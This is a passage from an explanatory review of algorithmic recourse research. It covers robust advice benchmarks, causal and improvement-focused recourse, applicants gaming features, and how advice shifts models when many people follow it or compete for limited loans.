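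Ceccon and colleagues describe their recommendations as guaranteed for T rounds, but the guarantee is a goal of the training, and they acknowledge that they have no proof that their learning method converges. Applicants advised while the system is still learning could also get poor recommendations.

### Do the published results hold up?

Ahmed and colleagues built *Recourse Bench* partly to answer this question. They collected 27 recourse methods, listed the main claims in each original paper, and reran the supporting experiments where they could. They counted a figure as reproduced if their result came within 15% of the original.

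For ROAR, 36 of 72 figures passed. Its average validity was generally close to the published values, but one of its cost measures, which the original researchers had learned from simulated comparisons between features, often was not. The claim that ROAR protects advice is therefore better supported than any exact figure for the cost of that protection. For stable-neighbour search, 17 of 36 figures passed. That count may be too harsh, because some of the original failure rates were zero, so any other result differs from them by an infinite percentage. The rerun did confirm that none of the method's advice on German credit failed after the removal of one training record.

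Two other robust methods did far better, with 57 of 58 figures for APAS and 18 of 20 for ProPlace. APAS certifies advice by checking it against random changes to a network's weights.

These are the benchmark's results for each method with a small neural network and the corrected German credit data. LARR is Kayastha and colleagues' method, with β set to 0.5.

| Method | Worked on the original network | Also worked after the correction |
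|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% |

The benchmark used at most 50 people per test, so the order of the four methods that scored between 68% and 76% is weak evidence that any one is better than another. PROBE's low figure should not count heavily against it, because its designers built it for people who carry out advice imperfectly, and the benchmark ran it with a permitted failure rate of 35%. The result for APAS is more troubling because more than half of the advice that worked at first failed after a real correction to the data, even though its published figures were among the easiest to reproduce.

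Despite LARR's perfect score, its advice sometimes failed even with no change of model. On the neural network, none of its advice worked for the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, while 78% worked for Give Me Some Credit and 72% for census data about income. A lender would have to test LARR on its own model before relying on it.

Robust advice can also be impractical. ROAR changed all seven of the model's features on COMPAS and all 20 on Give Me Some Credit, while Wachter and colleagues' method changed only one on COMPAS. The benchmark lists age group and sex as unchangeable in both datasets, so some of ROAR's advice was apparently impossible to follow. Stable-neighbour search changed about five features on COMPAS and 15 on Give Me Some Credit, and between 14% and 24% of its advice failed on the current network.

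### Changes outside the chosen set

A robust guarantee covers only the models in the set that the lender chose, and the lender has to choose that set before knowing how the model will change. When Kyaw and colleagues tested advice for small-business loans on a model trained on later data, ROAR sometimes gave a better trade-off between the effort required of applicants and validity than their own optimal algorithm. They suggest that this model lay much further from the original than their limit allowed. If so, their algorithm's optimality did not extend to it.

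The set can also depend on an arbitrary choice, such as how the lender records its data. Suppose the lender records income and savings as differences from their averages, 6 and 5. The applicant becomes (−1, −3), and the same rule now accepts a total of at least −1. If each weight can again move by 0.3 while the pass mark stays fixed, the worst-case formula requires only about $3,400 more in savings instead of $7,300, although nothing about the lender or the applicant has changed. If she saves that amount, the retrained rule, with weights of 1.2 and 0.7, would give her 9.8 on the original scale and refuse her. That rule falls outside the set because, on the new scale, its pass mark has changed as well as its weights. A promise to withstand "changes of up to 0.3" means little unless the lender also states how it measures income and savings and whether the pass mark can move.

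Defenders of robust recourse, such as Stępka and colleagues, accept that no advice can withstand arbitrarily large changes. Stępka and colleagues argue that clearly defining the set of changes covered is still an improvement on methods that never state it. They also tested advice against kinds of retraining it was not designed for. For example, they tested advice built to survive a new seed on networks trained on resampled data. The formal guarantee no longer applied, but between 81% and 94% of the advice stayed valid across these mismatches, against a target of 90%. In ROAR's experiments on artificial data, its advice failed more often as the shift in the data grew, but its failure rate rose much more slowly than that of ordinary advice.

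This is a good answer for routine retraining. But the three kinds of change in Stępka and colleagues' test are similar, since each produces a new model from essentially the same data, and none resembles a recession that alters who repays. *ElliCE* has the same limitation, because models that fit today's data equally well may all fit next year's badly. A wide box around the weights might include next year's model, but it would also include many models that no lender would use, and the applicant would have to make larger changes to be protected against all of them.

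A lender that has kept its old models could use them to choose its set more sensibly. It can work out the advice it would have given under each one and check how often following that advice would have led to approval under the next model. That would give it a reasonable allowance for ordinary refits, but not for a change of policy. If the lender drops savings from its model and requires an income of $60,000, the applicant with an income of $50,000 will be refused whether she has saved $3,000 or $93,000.

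## Does following the advice improve the person's situation or only the score?

Robust recourse protects an applicant against changes to the model, but it still assumes that she can reach the feature values in the advice and that reaching them will benefit her. Both assumptions can fail even if the lender never changes its model.

Advice to change one feature can fail when the action also changes others. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer in her job. Suppose these amounts trade off evenly, so that $2,500 and three months would also be enough. If she has been with her employer for two years and leaves for a job that pays $8,000 more, she covers the income gap but loses 24 months of employment, which leaves her more than three times as far from approval as before. If she stays and gets a $2,500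 raise after three months, the lender approves her, although she has met neither condition in full. If a $5,000 raise would take six months of gruelling work, she would qualify just as soon by staying in her job without the extra work.

### Searching for actions

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest intervention instead of the nearest acceptable set of features:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) = accept

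Here A is a set of interventions, and x_A is the person's features after she carries them out. The method finds x_A in the three steps described earlier: it infers her unobserved factors, sets the variables she acts on, and recomputes every variable they affect.

In one example, a woman earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000, and her total is $200,000. If salary and balance were independent, she would need either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, which accounts for $22,500 of her balance, and unobserved factors account for the other $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000 and the $2,500 stays the same, her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total is exactly $225,000. A $10,000 raise is enough because each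 extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total.

Karimi and colleagues measure effort as a share of each feature's range in the data. By that measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance, the nearest counterfactual. Someone who finds it hard to get a raise might still prefer to save.

Ignoring the links between features can also produce advice that fails. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least one unit, say $10,000 a year. An applicant has a surplus of half a unit, so a counterfactual explanation tells him to earn another half. But if he spends a share α of any extra income, a raise of δ increases his surplus by only (1 − α)·δ. He needs

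δ = 0.5 / (1 − α)

If he spends half of every extra dollar, the recommended $5,000 raise leaves him $2,500 short, and he needs a $10,000 raise instead. If he spends every extra dollar or more, no raise will get him the loan.

Karimi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data, using causal equations that they fitted by linear regression. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The counterfactual explanation amounted to advice to wait until he was 38. The lowest-effort intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months, and it took 42% less effort. For 50 refused people, the counterfactual advice took an average of 39% more effort than the lowest-effort intervention with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. The comparison could not have favoured the counterfactual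 advice, because Karimi and colleagues prove that the lowest-effort intervention never takes more effort than counterfactual advice that works, and the size of the difference is only as reliable as the fitted equations.

The form of the intervention also matters. Setting savings to a fixed value removes the effect of income on savings, as if the applicant had stopped saving from her salary, while an additive intervention keeps that effect. Suppose the applicant at (5, 2) gets a $5,000 raise and decides to put aside another $2,000. If this fixes her savings at 4, her total is 9.5 and the lender refuses her. If the $2,000 is added to what she saves from her higher income, her savings reach 4.5 and her total is 10.

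Even with the right equations, the result is only a forecast. Plečko and colleagues compare the applicant to a student retaking an exam, whose ability is probably much the same but whose sleep and stress may have changed.

### Acceptance without improvement

These equations leave out repayment, so the search can recommend actions like the loan from the applicant's brother, which raised her recorded savings but not her ability to repay. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to increase a bank balance. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

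König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call an action "gaming" if it leads to acceptance without improvement. The applicant need not intend to deceive anyone. Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as a special case of the mismatch between features and actions, as when an applicant raises their savings in a different way from the one the lender had in mind.

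König and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hospital that wants to admit only visitors without Covid. In their simulated population, half the people are vaccinated. Vaccinated people don't have Covid and unvaccinated people do, except that a hidden factor reverses this for 9% of people. Infected people have symptoms and healthy people don't, except in 5% of cases. A logistic regression trained on this population admits everyone without symptoms, whether or not they are vaccinated, and its decisions are correct about 95% of the time.

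In an example from König and colleagues, a model screens visitors for infection. A visitor with symptoms can get in by being vaccinated and symptom-free, or just by suppressing the symptoms with cough drops. The example sets the effort of changing symptoms at 0.1 and of changing vaccination status at 0.5, so both counterfactual and causal recourse recommend the cough drops. The causal method correctly predicts how cough drops change the features and the model's prediction, but cough drops don't treat the infection. Among visitors who follow the advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%. The 5% it still classifies correctly are healthy people it had wrongly turned away.

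Gaming can hurt the person who does it. A borrower who games her score to get a loan she can't repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused her. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that people can be better off in the long run when an institution anticipates gaming, even if they lose a short-term gain.

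### Advice that aims at improvement

König and colleagues replace the requirement of acceptance with one of improvement. Let Y = 1 be the good outcome, such as being free of Covid or repaying a loan. Their method looks for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to γ(a) ≥ a chosen level, such as 0.95

where γ(a) is the probability that Y = 1 after the action. If every action costs something, the method recommends only changes to cause variables, because changing anything else has a cost and no effect on Y.

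The method comes in two versions, which differ in what they use to calculate γ. The individual version uses everything known about the person before she acts:

γ_ind(a) = P(Y = 1 after a, given all her features before a)

The lender does not know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To estimate whether the applicant would repay after taking the recommended action, the calculation therefore considers both possibilities, weights them by the model's prediction, infers the unobserved factors in each case and recomputes the outcome. This requires the full structural causal model, which is rarely available, as Majumdar and Valera (2024) point out in *CARMA*.

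The subgroup version needs only the causal graph, plus the assumption that no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once. It uses only the features that the action cannot affect, and calculates the average result for people who share them:

γ_sub(a) = P(Y = 1 after a, given the features that a does not affect)

In the Covid example, no observed feature qualifies, so the subgroup is the whole population, and vaccination has a 91% chance of success. The individual version gives an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms a chance of about 99.5%. The hidden factor keeps some unvaccinated people healthy, and her symptoms make it very unlikely that she is one of them. (These are the figures for a future visit, since a vaccine would not cure her on the spot.)

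An applicant also wants to know whether improving will get her accepted. Suppose the predictor is right on average about people who take the action, so their average score is γ. Let t be the pass mark and η the share of them whom the predictor accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)·t, which rearranges to

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a pass mark of 0.5, at least 90% of those who act will be accepted. The guarantee is weaker for stricter lenders. If a lender accepts only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, the same γ guarantees acceptance for only half of those who act.

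The condition that the predictor is right on average also takes some effort to meet. The best possible ordinary predictor meets the subgroup version if no hidden factors interfere and the original data included people like those who have now acted. The individual version uses information from before the action, which an ordinary predictor does not have.

König and colleagues illustrate the difference between a person's outcome and her score with a chain of three variables. The first and last are features, and the middle one is the outcome. Each variable passes its value to the next, with a 50% chance of an increase of 1, but the last cannot exceed 2. A person whose features are 0 and 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so if she raises her first feature to 1, her outcome will be 2. A predictor that uses only her new features, 1 and 2, gives that outcome a probability of two-thirds. (The paper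 gives one half, but the cap makes an outcome of 2 twice as likely as an outcome of 1.) König and colleagues therefore propose a second predictor that also uses the person's old features and the action she took. A lender using it could give different scores to two applicants with identical current features.

### What the experiments found

König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The first two settings use abstract variables as features. In one, all the features cause the outcome, and in the other, one feature is an effect of it. In the third, an employer predicts programming skill from experience, education and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The fourth is a more detailed version of the Covid example. The table shows the individual versions of causal and improvement-focused recourse,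 both with a target of 95%. The refits are other models with similar accuracy trained on the same data. Costs are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| All features are causes | Causal | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All features are causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
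| One feature is an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| One feature is an effect | Causal | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| One feature is an effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Causal | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
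| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening | Causal | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming example, the first two methods produced only advice to polish a GitHub profile, for instance by submitting more code changes. Following this advice got every applicant accepted without making anyone a better programmer. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain more work experience.

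In the first setting, every feature is a cause, so gaming does not explain why fewer than half the people improved. They did not improve more often because ordinary advice takes them only as far as the pass mark, a score of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of the good outcome. Improvement-focused advice therefore does better partly because it requires a higher probability of success. A lender could get that part of the benefit by giving ordinary advice that aims further above the pass mark, as long as the advice concerned only causes.

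Ordinary advice still led to a favourable decision after refitting in 60% to 76% of cases in three settings and in nearly all cases in the Covid setting, so König and colleagues go too far in concluding that this is unlikely. A model refitted on the same data can still give better scores to people who hide their symptoms. This is less likely if the model is refitted on data from people who have already followed the advice, because their outcomes show that hiding symptoms did not make them healthier.

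The cost figures depend on values that the researchers chose. In the programming example, they set the cost of a step up in education or experience at 5 and that of an extra code submission at 0.0001, which helps explain why improvement cost about a hundred times as much as gaming. Improvement does not always cost more. In the setting with one effect variable, lowering the target to 75% reduced the average cost to 2.16, slightly below that of the other two methods, and 77% of people still improved.

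The subgroup version was less dependable. In the Covid setting, its target was a 75% chance of improvement, but only 61% of people improved. König and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the makeup of the subgroups. A subgroup can include people the model had already accepted, so its average is a poor estimate of the chance of improvement for people the model refused. All these results are a best case, because the researchers used the true causal model both to produce the advice and to simulate the effects of following it.

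### Why it matters which features people change

A model trained on records of people who were not following advice learns which features go together with the outcome. It may predict well for similar people, but that is no reason to trust its prediction for someone who has changed a feature on purpose. König and colleagues made this argument in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021).

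In the Covid example, 95% of people without symptoms are healthy, but only 5% of those who got rid of their symptoms with cough drops are. The relation between symptoms and infection has changed for people who follow the advice, which is called concept shift. If people get vaccinated instead, the share of vaccinated people rises, but a vaccinated person is still 91% likely to be healthy. This is called covariate shift, and the model's predictions remain sound. König and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor remains sound when people change only causes of the outcome and no hidden factor influences several variables at once.

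But hidden factors are common. Góis and colleagues suggest that education may predict repayment only because both depend on a person's socioeconomic background. In that case, an applicant who gets a degree to qualify for a loan would improve her score without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who mistook education for a cause of repayment would recommend the degree as a way to improve her chances of repaying.

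Góis and colleagues also prove that a classifier using only causes can classify everyone correctly after people have responded to it, if its standard is very demanding. Suppose people who earn between $60,000 and $80,000 may or may not repay, depending on hidden factors, while everyone above $80,000 repays. The lender sets its pass mark at $80,000, and everyone in the uncertain range raises their income to meet it, which the proof assumes they can all do.

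The evidence from real data is less favorable to causal models. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) trained models in one domain and tested them in another, for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate in both domains than models restricted to causes. The result held when they allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causes.

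This counts against any general claim that models built on causes work better in new domains. It does not settle what happens when people deliberately change their features in response to advice, since a new domain need not involve such changes. A lender can also act on both findings by using every useful feature for prediction but giving advice only about causes. König and colleagues favour this approach because features that people can game, such as symptoms, are often highly predictive. However, gaming still raises the score, so an applicant who learns how the model works can ignore the lender's advice and game those features instead if that is easier.

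### People whom improvement advice does not help

Some people have no way to improve. In the simple Covid example, vaccination is the only cause, so a vaccinated visitor with symptoms has nothing left to do. A retired borrower on a fixed pension who already saves what she can is in much the same position. Others could improve their situation, but only through an impractical step, such as earning a degree that takes years and costs more than the loan is worth. The lender can honestly tell these applicants that it has no useful advice, but they still won't get the loan.

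Improvement is also the wrong goal for someone the model has misjudged. In the Covid example, about 5% of the visitors with symptoms are healthy, and cough drops would get them the admission they should already have had. Similarly, a loan applicant who would have repaid needs only to be accepted. If the lender advises her to spend two years raising her income, she will be working to qualify for a loan she could already have repaid.

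## What happens when many people follow the same advice?

A lender that advises one applicant can treat the rest of its data as fixed. If it advises ten thousand, many of them will reapply and their records will enter the data for the next model, so the advice itself can move the decision boundary. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of performative shift with a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. The people it invited to interviews in the past often had a master's degree in the subject or, if self-taught, a lot of activity on GitHub. The company can therefore advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or contribute code more regularly.

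A degree teaches software engineering, so applicants who follow advice to get one become better engineers, and the next model will probably still reward degrees. Activity on GitHub is an effect of skill, but some tools generate daily commits (recorded changes to code) automatically. If many applicants follow advice to increase their activity by using these tools, activity will no longer indicate skill, and the refitted model may ignore it. The company would then reject these applicants a second time, and self-taught programmers whose activity is genuine would also lose credit for it.

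### Advice that survives its own effects

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts every set of features that the old model accepted. They assume that the refitted model is the best possible predictor for a mixture of two groups:

α · (all original applicants) + (1 − α) · (rejected applicants after following the advice)

The pass mark stays fixed, and the condition has to hold for every α from 0 to 1, so that it holds however many people follow the advice.

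Advice meets this condition if knowing how a person got her new features would not improve the company's prediction from the features alone. Two applicants with identical features then have the same chance of being qualified, even if only one of them followed advice. Automated commits do not meet the condition, and neither did cough drops in the Covid example.

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can defeat itself in only two ways:

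- The advice tells people to change an effect variable, such as GitHub activity.
- An effect variable influences who gets advice or what the advice recommends, even if the recommended action changes only causes.

### A degree that stops counting

An example from the same paper shows how advice to get a degree can fail. Half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the company cannot observe, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The company invites anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

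| Applicant | Autonomy | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|
| No degree, inactive | 0 to 0.55 | 0% |
| No degree, active | 0.55 to 1 | 100% |
| Degree from the start, active | 0 to 1 | 55% |
| Degree after following advice, active | 0 to 0.55 | 18% |

The company rejects only the inactive applicants without a degree and advises them to get one. When they return, they have the same features as other graduates. But their autonomy is at most 0.55, and only those above 0.45 are now qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, of them.

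Suppose these returners make up 20% of the new training data. Half of the remaining 80% have a degree, so 60% of the people in the data are graduates, and a third of those are returners. The share of graduates who are qualified is now

(0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / 0.6 ≈ 0.43

This is below 0.5, so the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one from the start. (The paper gives 0.48, because it counts returners as a fifth of graduates instead of a third, but that is also below 0.5.) Under the same assumptions, returners would need to make up only a little over 7% of the data for the model to reject all graduates.

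The degree did help, since 18% of the people who got one because of the advice became qualified. But the company picked them out by their inactivity on GitHub, which indicated low autonomy, and the degree then hid that sign. The example also depends on a low standard for advice. A company that used the individual version of improvement-focused recourse with a 95% target would not recommend a degree to people with an 18% chance of becoming qualified.

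If the company wants a guarantee in every such setting, its decision model has to ignore effect variables. König and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the model much less accurate, and that whoever provides the advice may have no control over it.

### Two assumptions that restore the guarantee

Advice to change only causes is performatively valid under either of two assumptions about the unobserved factors.

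In one case, the unobserved factors are new each time. König and colleagues imagine a patient in a closed psychiatric ward who asks to spend a day outside. The staff judge the risk from the patient's long-term record and a quick examination of the day's mood. The unobserved factors, such as the weather and the choice of examination questions, change daily. The staff therefore learn nothing from an earlier examination about those factors on the day of the next request, and advice based on that examination cannot pick out people with persistently bad luck.

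The other assumption is that the unobserved factors stay the same when a person acts, and that her features give the same information about those factors before and after. Suppose skill is training plus talent, and GitHub activity is skill plus enthusiasm. Then activity minus training always equals talent plus enthusiasm. Someone with training of 2 and activity of 3 has talent and enthusiasm totaling 1. If she raises her training to 4, her activity rises to 5 and the total is still 1, the same as for anyone who started with those values, so the company can safely treat them alike. The assumption fails in the degree example because activity indicates autonomy only among people without a degree.

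Neither assumption protects advice to change effects. In a numerical version of the ward example, a patient's safety on a given day is her long-term score plus chance, and her examination result is her safety plus more chance. The long-term score and both chance terms follow standard normal distributions. The staff approve an outing if the long-term score and the examination result total at least zero. A patient with a long-term score of −1 therefore needs a result of 1, which she can get by giving different answers. Patients who get these two scores without advice have a 50% chance of being safe. For patients who only changed their answers, the examination result no longer helps predict safety, and the long-term score alone gives a 16% chance. After refitting, the staff refuse everyone with a negative long-term score who followed the advice.

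König and colleagues conclude in a corollary that, if one of the two assumptions about unobserved factors holds, performative validity can be guaranteed without further assumptions only for improvement-focused recourse, which recommends changes only to causes. The corollary's last sentence is easy to misread because the condition about unobserved factors appears only in the sentence before it. Without that condition, the guarantee would contradict the degree example. A lender therefore cannot assume that its advice is safe merely because it concerns causes.

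### Experiments with simulated applicants

König and colleagues then tested the three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on real college records, in which the model predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Each setting had one cause variable and one effect variable. The researchers made the effect easier to change, so counterfactual and causal recourse recommended changing it, while improvement-focused recourse recommended changing the cause. They then refitted the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The table shows the change in these people's acceptance rate, in percentage points, when the refitted model replaced the original.

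| Setting | Counterfactual | Causal, individual | Causal, subgroup | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

In the college setting, acceptance fell by about 80 points for counterfactual and causal recourse and did not change for improvement-focused recourse. No student acted on this advice. The researchers simulated students' actions and outcomes with linear equations, which they fitted to the college records using a causal graph from earlier work. Equations of this form satisfy the second assumption, so the theory already guaranteed no change for improvement-focused recourse, as it did in the two linear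 settings.

The other three settings are more informative because they do not satisfy that assumption, yet improvement-focused advice remained valid in all of them. In the cubic setting, people who followed the individual version were on average 21 percentage points more likely to be qualified than people with the same features in the old data, so the shift favoured them.

König and colleagues conclude that counterfactual and causal advice cause severe invalidity, but the nonlinear setting with multiplicative noise is an exception. The relation between features and outcome worsened there by 12 to 16 points on average, but in two of the three cases this moved almost nobody across the pass mark. Changing an effect variable can therefore invalidate advice, but doesn't always.

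### When every follower counts as a success

An earlier simulation found that the boundary can also move the other way. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, ran 50 rounds of advice and retraining. In each round, 5% of the people in the refused group received advice and followed it exactly, and the model was then trained further on the changed data. The researchers tested several methods of generating advice on four artificial datasets, two real credit datasets and one on house prices.

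The boundary tended to move into the refused group, so later applicants needed smaller changes to get accepted. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a bank in this position would lend to more people, but its borrowers would be less creditworthy on average. The models also got worse at classifying people outside the experiment. On artificial data with overlapping groups, even the gentlest methods lowered the F-score by 5 to 10 points. This score combines the precision of a model's approvals with the share of good applicants it finds. On records of credit card customers, it fell by more than 10 points on average. In some cases, the first and last models disagreed about nearly a quarter of all people.

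These results depend on how the simulation records outcomes. It counts everyone who follows valid advice as a good borrower from then on, so the model trains on a growing number of supposedly good borrowers just past the old boundary. In the experiments of König and colleagues, the refitted model trains on the followers' actual outcomes, and the boundary shifts to their disadvantage. A bank that waited to see who repaid would be closer to the second case. Altmeyer and colleagues name their treatment of outcomes as a limitation. Their simulation also adds no new applicants, who would dilute the effect of the advice.

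Altmeyer and colleagues tested three remedies: requiring a higher predicted probability before a piece of advice counts as successful, penalising advice that would increase the model's errors, and steering people towards the average accepted applicant. All three reduced the shifts on the artificial data with overlapping groups, but the effects on real data were weaker. Under each remedy, individuals tend to have to do more in order to protect the model for everyone else, and they offer no rule for balancing this extra effort against that protection. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a bank or university harmed by a worsening model may stop giving advice.

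### More approvals and more mistakes

Advice can raise a lender's error rate before anyone refits the model. Suppose a lender refuses a group of people who each have a 10% chance of repaying, so its decision is wrong for 10% of them. If they follow advice that takes them just to the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50%, the lender approves them and is wrong for half, even though each is now more likely to repay. If following the advice gets them approved but leaves their chance of repaying at 10%, the lender is wrong for 90%.

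Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that this happens generally when the original classifier is the best possible one and its boundary lies where both outcomes are equally likely. If the improvement is real, the error rate rises by

½ · P(refused and follows the advice) − P(refused, follows the advice and would have repaid anyway)

The best classifier refuses only people who are more likely to default than repay, so the second term is smaller than the first whenever anyone follows the advice. A similar result holds for classifiers that are good but not the best.

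In the paper's main example, half the population would repay and half would not, and the features of each half follow a bell curve. If every refused person follows the advice, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% when the improvement is real, and to 50% when it is not. (The paper rounds the first figure to 0.1.)

Fokkema and colleagues call advice harmful whenever the error rate rises. In this example, real improvement raises the error rate because the lender now approves everybody, including many people with an even chance of default. But it also raises the share of people who would repay from 50% to 69%. Whether applicants are worse off depends on how much a default hurts a borrower compared with how much a loan helps, which the error rate doesn't measure.

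The result also depends on a pass mark of 50%, which is low for a lender. Suppose a cautious lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and refuses a group of people who each have a 60% chance. It is wrong about 60% of them, because they would have repaid. If the whole group follows advice and their actual chance of repaying rises to 90%, the lender approves them and is wrong about only 10%, so the advice lowers the error rate.

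The error rates of all ten classifiers tested rose on two artificial datasets. On a third, where one group formed a ring around the other, logistic regression's error rate fell from 52% to 36%, because its straight boundary had fitted the data so badly to begin with. On census data about income, with advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for boosted trees. Another classifier estimated the outcomes on real data, since nobody in those datasets had followed any advice.

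A lender that expects more mistakes can protect itself with a stricter model. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) explains that the lender can set its boundary so that only people it would have approved anyway can reach it. Suppose advice lets people raise their scores by up to 3 points, and the lender moves its pass mark from 10 to 13. Someone at (8, 2), who used to pass with a score of 10, must now save another $3,000. The applicant at (5, 2) can raise her score from 7 to 10, but the lender still refuses her.

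If the extra savings make people safer borrowers, the lender makes fewer mistakes than it did without advice, but the applicants have to do the work. If the savings improve their applications without making them safer borrowers, the same people get loans as before and their effort achieves nothing. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliable enough for wide use. Their theory supports this conclusion most strongly for advice that aims exactly at the decision boundary.

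### Designing the model and the advice together

The lender could also take people's responses into account when it fits the model. Avasarala and colleagues let the lender choose a linear scoring rule with weights w, knowing that people will act on it. Each person takes the action that best balances a higher score against its cost:

a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹ · G · w

C contains the costs of changing each feature, G describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others through the causal graph, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The actions also change the true outcome if they affect its causes.

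The lender then looks for a stable model, meaning one that it would get again if it refitted on the data after people had responded. It fits a model, lets people respond, refits, and repeats. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this process settles down if

κ < γ / (βΛ)

where γ measures how sharply the prediction error increases away from the best weights, β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes with the weights and the data, and Λ grows when actions are cheap or spread widely through the graph. When the condition holds, each refit changes the weights less than the one before. When people respond too strongly, the changes may never die out.

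On a simulated loan dataset with seven features, full refitting settled quickly when κ was small but did not settle at 5, 10 and 15. On Taiwanese credit card data, it settled at every value tested. A slower method, which moves the weights only a little in each round, made steady progress on both datasets. The stable models were close to the best ones that a long random search found, and their advantage over a model that ignored people's responses grew with κ.

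With constants estimated from the data, the theory's condition guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 0.00000001, at which people would hardly respond at all. The procedure often works far beyond that limit, but a lender would have to try it to find out whether it works for its own model.

The results also depend on a causal graph that the researchers assumed. They estimated the strength of each arrow in it by regressing each feature on its supposed causes. If the graph is wrong, the predicted responses are wrong too. For the Taiwanese data, they replaced the record of who defaulted with probabilities from a logistic regression, so "improvement" there means a better predicted probability.

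Another weakness is that the formula for a does not include the person's own features. Everyone therefore gets the same advice, including people with excellent scores, and the whole population shifts by the same amount. An ordinary linear regression could absorb this shift by changing its intercept, the constant added to every score, without changing its weights. The model here has no intercept, which may cause some of the instability.

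### A fixed number of places

Ceccon and colleagues simulated competition for limited places, which can make advice fail even if the model never changes. Suppose the lender can fund 40 loans per 100 applicants, and 40 people score at least 10. Thirty refused applicants then follow its advice and reach exactly 10. Seventy people now meet the old pass mark, but the original 40 still rank above or level with the newcomers, so a newcomer can get a loan only by winning a tie.

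Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found much the same in tests on four real and two artificial datasets. People advised to reach the original pass mark put in effort, but their acceptance rate was barely higher than with no advice. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated competition from new applicants and from other people who follow advice, and found that advice stayed reliable over time only under a small set of conditions. Successful advice can also increase competition. In the simulation by Ceccon and colleagues, people are more likely to reapply the more of the recommended changes they have made.

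Jabbari's remedy is to choose both who gets advice and what score each person should aim for, while predicting where the pass mark will end up. Some applicants must still be refused. If only 40% can succeed, at most two-thirds of the 60% who were first refused could get in, and only by displacing everyone who was first accepted.

On census data about income, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort, measured as distance in standardised features, from 0.25 to 1.5. The share of initially refused people who were then accepted rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, and their average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Personal targets had no advantage in this case, since giving everyone the same target led to about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of 0.61.

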